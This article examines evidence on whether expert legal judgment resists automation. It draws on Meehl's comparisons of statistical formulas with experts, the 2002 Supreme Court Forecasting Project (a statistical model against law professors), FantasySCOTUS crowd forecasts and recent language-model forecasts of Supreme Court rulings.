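# Does expert judgment in law resist automation better than simpler legal tasks? The evidence

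## The claim that legal judgment resists automation, and how to test it

Legal automation is the use of computers to do work that lawyers, judges and their staff would otherwise do, such as searching documents, checking contracts, predicting rulings, drafting advice and, in some proposals, deciding disputes. Much of it now runs on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text on request. A common view among lawyers is that computers will take over the routine work and leave the judgment to people. Routine tasks are those that explicit steps can fully describe, such as finding a date in a contract. Judgment means choosing among defensible answers when no rule or lookup settles the question.

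Most legal work falls somewhere between the two. Suppose a baker who rents a shop has a dispute with her landlord over a leaking roof. Finding the repairs clause in her forty-page lease is lookup, and anyone who can read could check the result. Noticing that the clause makes her pay for the entire roof, with no cap, takes a sense of what such leases normally contain. Forecasting whether a court would enforce the clause means weighing facts and precedents, though the court's ruling will eventually show whether the forecast was right. Advice is harder to check, because whether she should sue, settle or move out depends on her savings and how much she dreads a hearing. If the case reaches a judge and the lease requires the landlord to act "within a reasonable time", the judge has to decide whether eleven weeks was reasonable.

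In its strongest form, the claim is about that whole sequence. Its defenders can accept that a computer will find the clause faster than any paralegal, and that lawyers make mistakes. They maintain that the expert's advantage over the machine grows from the clause to the verdict, and that this pattern will persist as machines improve because it comes from the kind of task, not from a temporary technical limit.

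In his 2023 year-end report on the US federal courts, Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted legal questions with line calls in tennis. Optical systems now call serves at many tournaments, and the ball either hit the line or did not. Legal questions, he wrote, "often involve gray areas that still require application of human judgment" (Fortune, 2024). Taylor (2026), in *Lawyers’ judgement becoming ‘more valuable, not less’ in age of AI*, reported much the same view from Luke Kendall, an executive at the Australian law firm Gadens, which had begun customising contract-review software in 2023.

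In Vos (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech to the Judicial Institute for Scotland, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said he expected lawyers and judges to use AI in every aspect of their work. He also predicted programmes that could decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”* (2026). That complicates the sequence in the baker's story, because how open the answer is matters, whoever gives it. A judge who orders payment of an undisputed debt may exercise less judgment than a junior lawyer reading a lease.

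### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

The economic version of the claim is older than language models. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers do only what their stored instructions specify. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. They classed record-keeping and calculation as routine, and legal writing as nonroutine, along with medical diagnosis, persuading and managing people.

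For legal writing and its neighbours they predicted more than survival. They expected "strong complementarities", meaning that computers would make the people who do such work more productive. The model behind this is short:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because C adds to R, a computer can replace a routine worker completely. It cannot replace nonroutine labour, because N multiplies everything else. If β is one half and cheap computers quadruple R + C, an extra hour of nonroutine work produces twice as much as before. One of the paper's examples is that more comprehensive bibliographic searches improve legal research.

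American data for 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Autor and colleagues matched government descriptions of occupations to census and survey records, and scored each kind of task on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. By 1998 the average had risen to 58.7 for nonroutine analytic tasks and to 62.2 for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, while it had fallen to 44.4 for routine cognitive tasks. The shifts were largest in industries that computerised rapidly. This is good evidence about what computers did to jobs in those decades, but much weaker evidence about legal writing. The paper uses legal writing as an example and makes a prediction about it, but does not measure how well a machine drafts a brief.

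The argument that computers could not do legal writing rested on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Autor and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the skill of a driver as an example. Applied to law, the argument is roughly that an experienced solicitor senses a problem with a clause before she can explain it. If she cannot state the rule she is using, the argument goes, no programmer can code it, and so no computer can do what she does.

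The last step is the weak one. Autor and colleagues also classed steering a car through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine for the same reason. Computers now do both. Engineers didn't write out the rules but trained programs on huge numbers of examples, and the programs learned patterns that no driver could have listed. The 2003 paper left room for this, stating that such tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. A footnote mentioned neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, as a technology under development that had so far played little role. Language models are neural networks that learn from text, and lawyers have produced an enormous amount of it.

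So the argument from tacit knowledge no longer gives much reason to think that machines *must* fail at legal judgment. It may still apply to skills that leave few traces in writing, like telling that a client is holding something back. But researchers have to measure whether machines actually fall behind as tasks require more judgment.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists had been making such measurements for decades. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each offender he took 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how offenders would do on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,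 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists did slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned such comparisons into a research programme with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the information mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. Meehl drew on 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and concluded that in all but one the statistical predictions roughly equalled or beat the clinician's, as reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A critic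 showed a year later that the statistics in the exception were inflated, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie.

The largest test in their article is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which William Grove and four colleagues reported in full in 2000. They looked for every English-language study since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a health matter both by expert judgment and by a mechanical method. They excluded studies in which the two methods made predictions about different people, and studies in which each method had some information that the other lacked. That left 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. In most of these studies the expert had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more.

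For each study, Grove and colleagues put the median difference between the formula and the experts on a common scale. They counted one as better only if the gap was at least 0.1, about the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts did better in 8. Those 8 had no field or profession in common, so they did not point to an area where experts could safely rely on their own judgment. Experience and years of training made little or no difference.

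Nearly half the studies found a tie between experts and formulas, so the formulas did not win as decisively as people sometimes say. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less, which is a practical argument for a parole board. On whether expert judgment resists automation, a tie already counts against the experts, because they usually had more information than the formula and still did no better.

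All these studies concern predictions that somebody can later check, so they cover only part of the baker's problem. They bear on forecasting a ruling but provide little evidence about advising or deciding. Formulas can also depend on human judgment for their inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a scale of 30 items correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, but some of those items were impressionistic ratings of the patient. People still made the observations that the formula combined. To use such a formula in law, people first had to reduce each dispute to a handful of coded facts, as researchers did when they compared a statistical model with law professors on the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. Language models remove that step because they take the documents as they are.

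### What "resists better" means

Richard Susskind, who has written about law and technology for some 45 years, thinks the worry about judgment confuses process with outcome. According to *Susskind* (Rose, 2026), he argues that asking whether a machine can exercise judgment is a little like asking whether submarines can swim. He sees judgment as the human way of managing uncertainty, so he asks instead whether machines can handle uncertainty. He thinks they plainly can, because they draw on far more data than one person's experience provides.

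The part about outcomes seems right, and it is how Meehl proceeded. The rest needs more support. A machine could handle uncertainty without doing so as well as a good lawyer, and only a comparison on actual cases can show whether it matches one. Susskind also allows that society may want human beings in criminal cases for their own sake. That would be a refusal to automate, and no performance score could show it to be mistaken.

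The comparison needs a lawyer baseline: the score of human lawyers who do the same task under the same scoring as the machine. Subtract the machine's score from it and what remains is the experts' lead. **Judgment resists automation better than lookup if the experts' lead grows as tasks need more judgment.**

The machine's score has to be compared with lawyers' scores on the same tasks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose lawyers find 95% of the repair clauses in a stack of leases and a machine finds 96%. On forecasting court rulings about repairs, the lawyers get 61% right and the machine 62%. The machine's score is 34 points lower on forecasting, but so is the lawyers', so the drop doesn't show that forecasting resists automation better. If the lawyers had scored 80% on the forecasts, they would have gone from one point behind the machine to 18 ahead, and the claim would have real support.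 A high machine score can also mislead, because a machine that spots 90% of risky clauses is still behind lawyers who spot 99%.

Leads on different tasks are hard to compare, however. When a forecast has two possible outcomes, random guessing is right about half the time, so skill can only raise accuracy from 50% towards 100%, and luck in the courtroom makes the top of that range unreachable. A small lead in forecasting may therefore reflect more skill than a lead of the same size in clause-finding.

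### Scoring an answer

Every score also depends on a yardstick, which is what an answer must match to count as right. Studies of legal work commonly use four.

- **The court's actual ruling.** A forecaster says the baker will win, the court rules, and the forecast was right or wrong. The ruling itself may be one that another judge would not have made.
- **An answer key.** Lawyers agree in advance that a lease contains 12 risky clauses, and a program that finds 9 of them scores 75%. If it flags a thirteenth that the lawyers overlooked, the key counts that as an error.
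- **The settled law.** Where a statute plainly requires written notice, a decision that accepts a phone call is wrong, however sympathetic the tenant and however senior the judge.
- **The preference of blind graders.** In a blind comparison, graders choose between two answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They might read two letters of advice to the baker, marked A and B, and prefer the machine's in 55 pairs out of 100. They may also be rewarding smooth prose.

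The claim is hard to test because the way performance is measured tends to change with the amount of judgment a task requires. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) contrasts a tool that sorts requests for legal help by area of law, which researchers can check against lawyers' own labels, with a tool that drafts a court filing, where reasonable people disagree about strategy. The paper argues that the tasks that are hardest to evaluate tend to be the ones whose automation would change the profession most. If experts outperform AI at giving advice but not at finding clauses, the difference could therefore come from the switch from checkable answers to graders' preferences. The most informative studies vary the amount of judgment and keep the measure fixed.

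Accuracy is the share of predictions or answers that are correct, so 70 right out of 100 is 70%. But if landlords win 65 of those 100 disputes, always picking the landlord scores 65% without any knowledge of law. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 tenants a 70% chance each, about 14 should win. Calibration matters to the baker, who might reject a settlement on hearing "90%" but accept the same offer on hearing "60%".

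Leakage, in which a test gives the model information about the answer, is the flaw most likely to make a model look better than it is. *The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of research on using computers to process legal text, found that the most common task was predicting judgments and that researchers typically took the facts of each case from the court's own opinion. The judge writes that opinion knowing who has won. If it dwells on four letters about the roof that a landlord ignored, a model can guess from the emphasis alone that the landlord lost. A lawyer doesn't have that hint before the hearing. A language model may also have seen the result in its training text, for instance in a news report about the case, so a careful test uses rulings issued after that text was collected.

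## Law professors and a statistical model forecast the Supreme Court's 2002 term

In 2002, political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim set out to predict every case in the US Supreme Court's October Term 2002 (OT2002), the yearly session that began that autumn. They compared forecasts from a statistical model with those from a panel of legal experts, all made before the Court ruled so that the outcomes couldn't influence them. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) reported that the model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59.1%.

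The Court's nine justices choose most of the appeals they hear and decide each by majority vote, either affirming or reversing the lower court's ruling. A forecaster therefore predicts one of two outcomes and can check the prediction against the actual ruling within months.

### Six facts and eleven trees

Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, explain how the model worked. They started with all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. For each case they recorded six facts that anyone could know before oral argument, the hearing at which lawyers address the justices:

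- the federal circuit, or appeals region, that the case came from
- the area of law, such as civil rights
- the type of petitioner (the party appealing), such as an employer or an injured person
- the type of respondent (the other party)
- whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or a conservative direction
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

None of these facts concerns the wording of a statute, an earlier precedent or what happened between the parties. Martin and colleagues chose them because they were available and might plausibly matter, not because a theory of judging dictated them. The researchers still had to read the petitioner's brief to code the area of law and the direction of the lower ruling, following a standard protocol.

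A program then built classification trees from the 628 cases, each tree being a series of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. The program looks for the question that best separates past liberal votes from past conservative ones, then repeats the search within each group.

The model used eleven such trees. One forecast whether the Court would rule unanimously in the liberal direction, and another whether it would rule unanimously in the conservative direction. If exactly one of these trees predicted unanimity, the model adopted that forecast. Otherwise, the other nine trees each forecast one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes determined the predicted outcome. Some justices' predicted votes also served as inputs to other justices' trees. The researchers then converted each liberal or conservative forecast into "affirm" or "reverse" by comparing it with the ruling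 below. For example, a liberal vote on a conservative ruling became a vote to reverse.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor sat near the ideological middle of the Court, and her vote often decided close cases. Her decision tree in the statistical model first split cases by whether the lower court's ruling was liberal, and it predicted that she would reverse every liberal ruling. For other rulings, the tree used further facts, such as the circuit, and it predicted that she would affirm a conservative ruling from the Second Circuit. Martin and colleagues warn that this does not mean the circuit caused her votes. They suspect the pattern came from how the justices select their cases.

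Two of that term's best-known cases challenged the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the law school treated race as one factor among many in judging each applicant. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the undergraduate college added a fixed number of points for every applicant from an underrepresented minority. A lawyer would see that difference as central, but the model's coding did not capture it. Both cases reviewed liberal rulings on civil rights and matched on all six facts, so O'Connor's tree predicted a vote to reverse in both.

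Justice O'Connor voted against the undergraduate admissions system and wrote the opinion upholding the law school's, so the model got her vote right in *Gratz* and wrong in *Grutter*. That error also made its forecast of the outcome in *Grutter* wrong. According to the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's page on the case, the model forecast a 5–4 reversal, but the Court affirmed 5–4. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the two cases had identical codes and a classification tree could not separate them.

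Being able to read both admissions policies helped the experts less than one might expect. They forecast *Gratz* correctly, but according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, only one of the three forecast *Grutter* correctly.

### The panel

The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate attorneys. Thirty-eight had clerked for a Supreme Court justice, 33 held named chairs, and five were current or former law school deans. The Supreme Court Forecasting Project planned to ask three specialists about each case and to give nobody more than three cases. Experts on the same case did not confer. Each received the lower court's opinion and citations to the parties' briefs, and could consult anything else. Before oral argument, they had to predict whether the Court as a whole and each justice would affirm or reverse.

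After each forecast, the researchers asked the expert which factors had mattered. Two-thirds of the responses rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important, and just over half rated their general ideology as important. So the experts did not expect the text of the law to settle everything. But large majorities considered half of the model's inputs (the circuit and the identity of each party) unimportant.

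The panel's score mostly reflects forecasts by professors, so it may not be a good baseline for practicing lawyers. Attorneys who argue appeals might forecast better than professors who write about them. But the panel's 12 attorneys forecast at most three cases each, and a maximum of 36 forecasts is too few to settle that question. The project's stated aim was to measure the experts' collective accuracy.

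### The scores

The Court heard argument in 76 cases that term. The researchers dropped three that the Court dismissed without an opinion, two in which the justices split evenly, and three that they could not code clearly as "affirm" or "reverse", which left 68. They counted a ruling as reversed if the Court vacated it (set it aside) or reversed it only in part.

| What the forecasts predicted | Model | Experts | Experts' lead | p-value |
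|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes, every expert forecast counted separately | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) | −15.9 points | 0.025 |
| Case outcomes, majority of the experts on each case, ties counted as wrong | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%) | −16.2 points | 0.067 |
| Case outcomes, majority of the experts on each case, ties settled by an assumed third forecast | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 64.7% | −10.3 points | 0.262 |
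| Individual justices' votes | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) | about +1 point | 0.571 |

The main comparison between the model and the experts has a p-value of 0.025, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 2.5% of the time if they were equally accurate. This is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But the calculation treats the 171 expert forecasts as independent, even though they covered only 68 cases. Experts forecasting the same case considered the same facts, and an unexpected ruling could mislead all of them.

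Pooling removes that problem by giving the panel one forecast per case, the one most of its experts made. In seven cases the panel had two experts who disagreed, and the result depends on how those cases are counted. If they count as wrong, the gap stays at about 16 points, but the p-value rises to 0.067 because there are fewer forecasts to compare. Martin and colleagues also tried assuming that a third expert would have broken each tie and been right as often as the panel generally was. That lifts the experts' accuracy to 64.7% and shrinks the gap to 10 points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.262).

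Without the seven cases, the experts' accuracy is 65.6%. That figure covers 61 cases and the model's 75% covers 68, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

The pooled figures seem fairer to me, since a client with three specialists on hand would ask all three. They still favour the model, but not by enough for one term to prove anything.

The code that applied the finished trees to the new cases contained a bug, so the forecasts the researchers first posted online differed from those the trees implied. The researchers replaced them with corrected forecasts and published the details. The trees did not change, but the correction weakens the guarantee that early posting provides.

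### Centrists and technicalities

The experts predicted individual votes about as well as the model but did much worse at predicting case outcomes. Both results are possible because a forecaster who gets eight of the nine votes right in a 5–4 case still gets the outcome wrong if the missed vote is the swing vote.

The experts were most accurate on the most liberal and most conservative justices and least accurate on those in the middle, and O'Connor was the justice they predicted worst. The model did significantly better than the experts on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and Chief Justice William Rehnquist. It takes little skill to predict that a committed liberal will vote liberal, and the model's tree for Justice John Paul Stevens predicted a liberal vote in nearly every case.

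Martin and colleagues think differences in how the experts and the model used past cases may explain part of this. Lawyers learn to reason from a few leading cases, whereas the model gave all 628 cases the same weight. That explanation is plausible for a justice like O'Connor, whose famous opinions may be a poor guide to her ordinary votes. But the contest could not test it, because the model and the experts also differed in nearly every other way.

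Experts did better where the law was technical. In the eight cases that the researchers classed as judicial power, mostly narrow points of procedure, the panel clearly beat the model. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a worker sued his employer in state court under a federal statute that allowed suits in either state or federal court, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the employer could move the case to federal court. The model forecast a 5–4 reversal. All three experts correctly forecast that the Court would affirm 9–0. The answer depended on statutory wording and precedent, neither of which the model had.

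In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, a challenge to an Act of Congress that had lengthened copyright by 20 years, the model correctly forecast that the Court would affirm, while both experts forecast a reversal. Many copyright scholars disliked the extension, so the two may have predicted the ruling they wanted, though the published results can't confirm that. The model did particularly well in the 16 cases on economic activity.

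This pattern fits poorly with the claim that judgment resists automation. The experts' advantage appeared in disputes where the legal materials came closest to determining the answer. It disappeared in the contested cases at the centre of the Court, where many answers were defensible and one would expect judgment to matter most. However, eight cases are weak evidence, and moving two or three of them to another category could change the pattern.

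### Seventy-five per cent against a rule that needs no data

A useful forecast of the Court's decisions must at least beat the always-reverse rule, which predicts every time that the Court will overturn the ruling below. The Court usually takes a case because some justices suspect that the lower court got it wrong, so reversals outnumber affirmances in most terms. A 75% score is therefore less impressive than it would be if the Court reversed half the time.

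The U.S. Supreme Court's *Granted & Noted List* (2003) records the result of every case in the term. The researchers dropped eight cases, and in the remaining 68, by their way of counting reversals, the Court reversed 49 and affirmed 19. The always-reverse rule is therefore correct in 72.1% of them. The reversal rate is similar across all 80 of the term's opinions, with 59 reversals, or 74%, according to a count that Joyner quotes in *9th Circuit*.

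The model got 51 of the 68 cases right, two more than it would have by always predicting reversal, which requires no information about the case. The two methods differ only where the model predicted that the Court would affirm, so its correct forecasts of affirmance outnumbered its wrong ones by exactly two. With only 68 cases, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 84%, so it is hard to tell whether the six facts added anything to the knowledge that the Court usually reverses.

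The experts did worse than the rule of predicting reversal in every case, even though they had read the briefs. Their majority forecasts were right in 40 cases, and would have been right in 47 if all seven ties had gone their way. They forecast too many affirmances. Nobody could know in October 2002 that the term's reversal rate would be 72%, but following the rule required knowing only that reversal was more likely than affirmance, which specialists in the Supreme Court presumably knew.

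The experts predicted fewer case outcomes correctly than the model did, which is evidence against the idea that human experts keep an advantage over machines in forecasting. But the gap came mainly from the experts' weak performance, so it is little evidence of the model's ability. A simple rule can often outscore legal experts at forecasting the Supreme Court's outcomes without automating anything that people would call legal judgment. The experts scored slightly higher than the model at predicting individual justices' votes, which suggests that they knew things about the justices that they failed to turn into accurate predictions of outcomes.

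### The symposium of 2004

The journal *Perspectives on Politics* published a symposium on the project in December 2004, with comments from political science, law and the press. In *Introduction to the Symposium*, Epstein sums up the responses and, like several of the commentators, reads the contest as a test of whether precedent and legal principle explain the rulings or the justices' politics do. Martin and colleagues reject that framing, since their experts considered politics and their model included whatever patterns were in the data. In their view, the difference between the two methods was the information each one used.

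Suzanna Sherry defended the importance of law by pointing to the procedural disputes, in which the experts outpredicted the model on every justice. Martin and colleagues largely agreed with her about those cases. They concluded that legal factors probably matter more in some areas than in others, but that for many cases the ability to analyse such factors "is not much help in predicting the Court's behavior".

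Gregory Caldeira would have been astonished by any other result, because a long line of studies, starting with Meehl's, had found that formulas match or beat experts. He also suggested that the panel may have done badly because its members were experts, with commitments that led them to discount inconvenient information, and that novices might have made fewer errors. The contest included no novices, so it did not test this idea.

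Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, made predictions in 16 cases that term. Twelve were right (also 75%), two were wrong and two were partly right. She credited the oral arguments, which she had heard before writing and which neither the model nor the panel could use. She also chose which cases to predict, so she could skip the hard ones. Her score shows that a well-informed person could forecast well with later information, but it isn't directly comparable to the panel's 59.1%.

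Susan Silbey urged caution about how forecasts might affect the law. She thought they might open it up to more people or trap everyone in a system of calculation.

The most basic limitation is that an affirm-or-reverse forecast leaves out most of what lawyers care about. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, from the same term, the Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex. Five justices relied on a constitutional right to liberty, which also invalidated similar laws elsewhere. O'Connor agreed with the result but relied on equal treatment, since the Texas law applied only to same-sex couples, and her reasoning would have left broader laws standing. A forecast of "reverse" is correct on either ground. Martin and colleagues accept the point and say they needed a binary answer to compare the two methods. They argue that a model could in principle forecast the legal grounds too, given a reliable way to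 code the arguments in hundreds of past cases, which they did not have.

The researchers acknowledge that a different term and panel might have produced a different winner. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), a forecasting study, calls the trees seminal work, but they were a tool for one term. The researchers kept the model online for the 2003 term but dropped the panel, mostly because recruiting experts and collecting their forecasts was too expensive and took too much organising.

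## Supreme Court forecasting since 2002: crowds, machine learning and language models

In 2009 Josh Blackman, a law professor, launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league modeled on fantasy sports, where anyone could forecast each justice's vote. It was a cheaper way to collect human forecasts than the expert panel of 2002. Players earned points for correct forecasts, and over the years the top prize ranged from a trophy gavel to $10,000.

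The players soon appeared to forecast about as well as the professionals. *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (Blackman, 2011) compared the crowd with Tom Goldstein of SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, on the last 14 cases of that year's term. The crowd was right on 11 of the 14 (79%), and Goldstein was right on 9 of the 12 he forecast (75%).

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed 636,859 forecasts of votes that 7,284 players had made over six terms. Only six players took part in all six. The researchers tried more than 275,000 ways of combining the forecasts, such as counting every player equally or counting only those with a good record so far. The best combination got 80.8% of cases right, which was then the highest documented score for forecasting the Court. That figure slightly overstates the crowd's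 accuracy, because nobody could have known in advance which combination would do best.

Anyone can join the FantasySCOTUS league, so its score is an imperfect measure of how well lawyers predict. *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the season's winner was a Russian master's student in political science who is not a lawyer. He scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, or 484 correct votes out of 495 at ten points a vote. If the published total is right, this is a very high score, but he was the best of many players and nobody could have picked him out beforehand. Still, his result suggests that following the justices closely may matter more for this task than a law degree.

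Algorithms lagged behind the crowd for years. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* describes the best known of them, a random forest, which grows many decision trees on random portions of the data and averages their forecasts. Unlike the 2002 trees, which worked only for one fixed set of nine justices, the random forest could handle any bench. The researchers therefore ran it on the Court's history from 1816 to 2015, forecasting each term after training it on earlier ones. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' votes. The Court affirmed in about 60% of cases in that period, so the always-reverse rule would have scored only about 40%. The rule does much better on the modern Court.

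Blackman wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that AI had "completely obliterated" his earlier work on algorithms. He said an AI agent can now forecast a case far more accurately than his own program could after hours of manual preparation. It is less clear whether language models also beat the crowd.

### A model trained on the sitting justices

The most thorough attempt is *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026), by Edward Stiglitz of Cornell University. He started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. For about a thousand cases since October Term 2010, he gathered the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. Much of this material has nothing to do with the outcome, so he used other language models to condense it. The condensed versions covered the legal stakes, how often each justice questioned each side, how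 friendly or hostile the questions were, and the order of interruptions.

He then trained Llama to connect these summaries with the justices' votes from OT2010 to OT2023, and held out OT2024 for testing. For a new case, the trained model, which he calls the Experience Model, gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A simulation draws nine votes from those probabilities 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together. The forecast for the case is the share of runs that end in reversal. The model receives no news coverage or expert commentary, and its forecast is final once oral argument ends.

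Stiglitz also ran older methods on the same term, which makes his comparison more useful than a list of scores from different years.

| Forecaster, OT2024 | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| Random forest, rerun | 75% | 68% |
| Random forest, rerun with only what was known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| Always-reverse rule | 73% | 65% |
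| 2002 model, rerun | 72% | 68% |

The 2002 model, simplified to handle changes in the Court's membership, scored a point below the always-reverse rule, which it had beaten by two cases in its original year. The random forest did slightly better than the rule only when its inputs included how long the Court took to decide. Decision time helps because quick rulings are usually unanimous, but a lawyer advising a client on the day of the argument doesn't know it yet.

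### Two or three cases

The gap between 82% and 76% comes from a small number of cases. The term had only 56 in Stiglitz's count, so each is worth almost two percentage points. The model got 46 of them right, and the crowd got 42 right of the 55 that FantasySCOTUS recorded. On the 54 cases that Stiglitz sorts by the justices' vote margin, the model leads 44 to 42, although that breakdown doesn't quite match the misses he lists elsewhere. One different ruling among those 54, in a case that only the model predicted correctly, would have produced a tie.

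With 56 cases, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. That range includes the accuracies of the crowd, the random forest and the always-reverse rule. Stiglitz also cautions about the sample size.

The nine cases in which the model forecast that the Court would affirm make its advantage over the always-reverse rule a little easier to judge. It was right in seven of them. Coin flips would have been right in seven or more about 9% of the time, so the model probably picked up something real about which rulings would survive. But it missed 8 of the term's 15 affirmances, so it still relied heavily on the fact that the Court usually reverses.

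Unlike the model, players in the crowd could read commentary, follow political news, see how long the Court was taking and change their forecasts until shortly before the ruling. A rough tie despite these advantages counts against the human forecasters, much as ties did in Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas. On individual votes, however, the crowd was ahead by about seven percentage points, or some 35 of roughly 500 votes. That lead is harder to attribute to luck, though the crowd's extra information may explain it.

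As in 2002, the humans predicted votes better than outcomes. The Experience Model's errors on votes did less harm to its outcome predictions. In unanimous cases, it predicted 87% of outcomes correctly but only 75% of votes.

The case summaries remain a possible source of leakage. Meta released Llama 3.1 before OT2024 began, so its training text could not have included the term's rulings. But Stiglitz used other, more advanced language models to write the summaries. If their training text included the rulings, the summaries could have been biased towards the actual result. Forecasts published before the rulings would remove that doubt, and Stiglitz has been posting them for OT2025.

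### Calibration

Stiglitz gives calibration as much weight as accuracy, and the evidence for the model is better on calibration. He sorted its vote forecasts into ten bands by stated probability and compared each band with the justices' actual votes. The average gap was about six percentage points. In every case where the model gave one outcome at least a 75% chance, that outcome happened.

Stiglitz also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability of reversal and the result (1 for a vote to reverse, 0 for a vote to affirm). Lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes, which he compares with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time. That baseline is easy to beat, because no sensible forecaster would be certain. Someone who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23. On case outcomes the model scored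 0.16, compared with about 0.20 for a forecaster who gave every case a 73% chance of reversal. The model's probabilities therefore contain information about particular cases, but less than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

FantasySCOTUS scores players on votes, not on stated confidence, so the OT2024 results don't show whether the crowd was better or worse calibrated.

### What the justices reveal at oral argument

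Stiglitz then trained a second version of the model on everything except the oral arguments. It predicted 40 of 56 cases correctly (71%, down from 82%), one fewer than the always-reverse rule. Its accuracy on votes was 70%, down from 74%. Without the transcripts, the lower court's ruling and the briefs gave the model no advantage over that rule in predicting winners.

Working through the briefs is the part of forecasting that most resembles what lawyers train for, but on its own it did not improve the score on outcomes. The experts in 2002 also had to make their predictions before oral argument, and they scored well below the same rule. Noticing which side the justices are pressing is a different skill. Stiglitz recalls that Chief Justice Roberts once studied 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time.

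The transcripts improved the model's predictions for some justices far more than for others. They raised its accuracy on Justice Neil Gorsuch's votes from about 55% to 70%, and by at least ten percentage points for Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, the two most liberal justices. Its accuracy hardly improved for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

Muzyka, the league's winner, also relies mainly on oral argument. He listens for friendly questions, because justices press both sides but rarely help an advocate they mean to vote against. He counts Alito among the justices who signal their votes most clearly, yet the arguments barely improved the model's forecasts of Alito's votes. Either Muzyka heard something in Alito's questions that Stiglitz's summaries left out, or the briefs already indicated how Alito would vote.

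### General-purpose models

Stiglitz trained his model specially for the task, but other researchers have given the documents to general-purpose language models and asked for a forecast. *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (Amit Haim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of several models on OT2023 cases. According to Stiglitz, the models got between 76% and 82% of cases right. The crowd got 83% that term. The term ended in the summer of 2024, so leakage is possible for any model whose training text runs later than that.

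Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case the Court heard in October Term 2025. All four models came out before the term began, which limits leakage, and all four now have successors. Stillwell and Harrington found some of the forecasts surprisingly accurate but argue that the standard scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological split of six conservatives against three liberals and reflected little analysis of the case.

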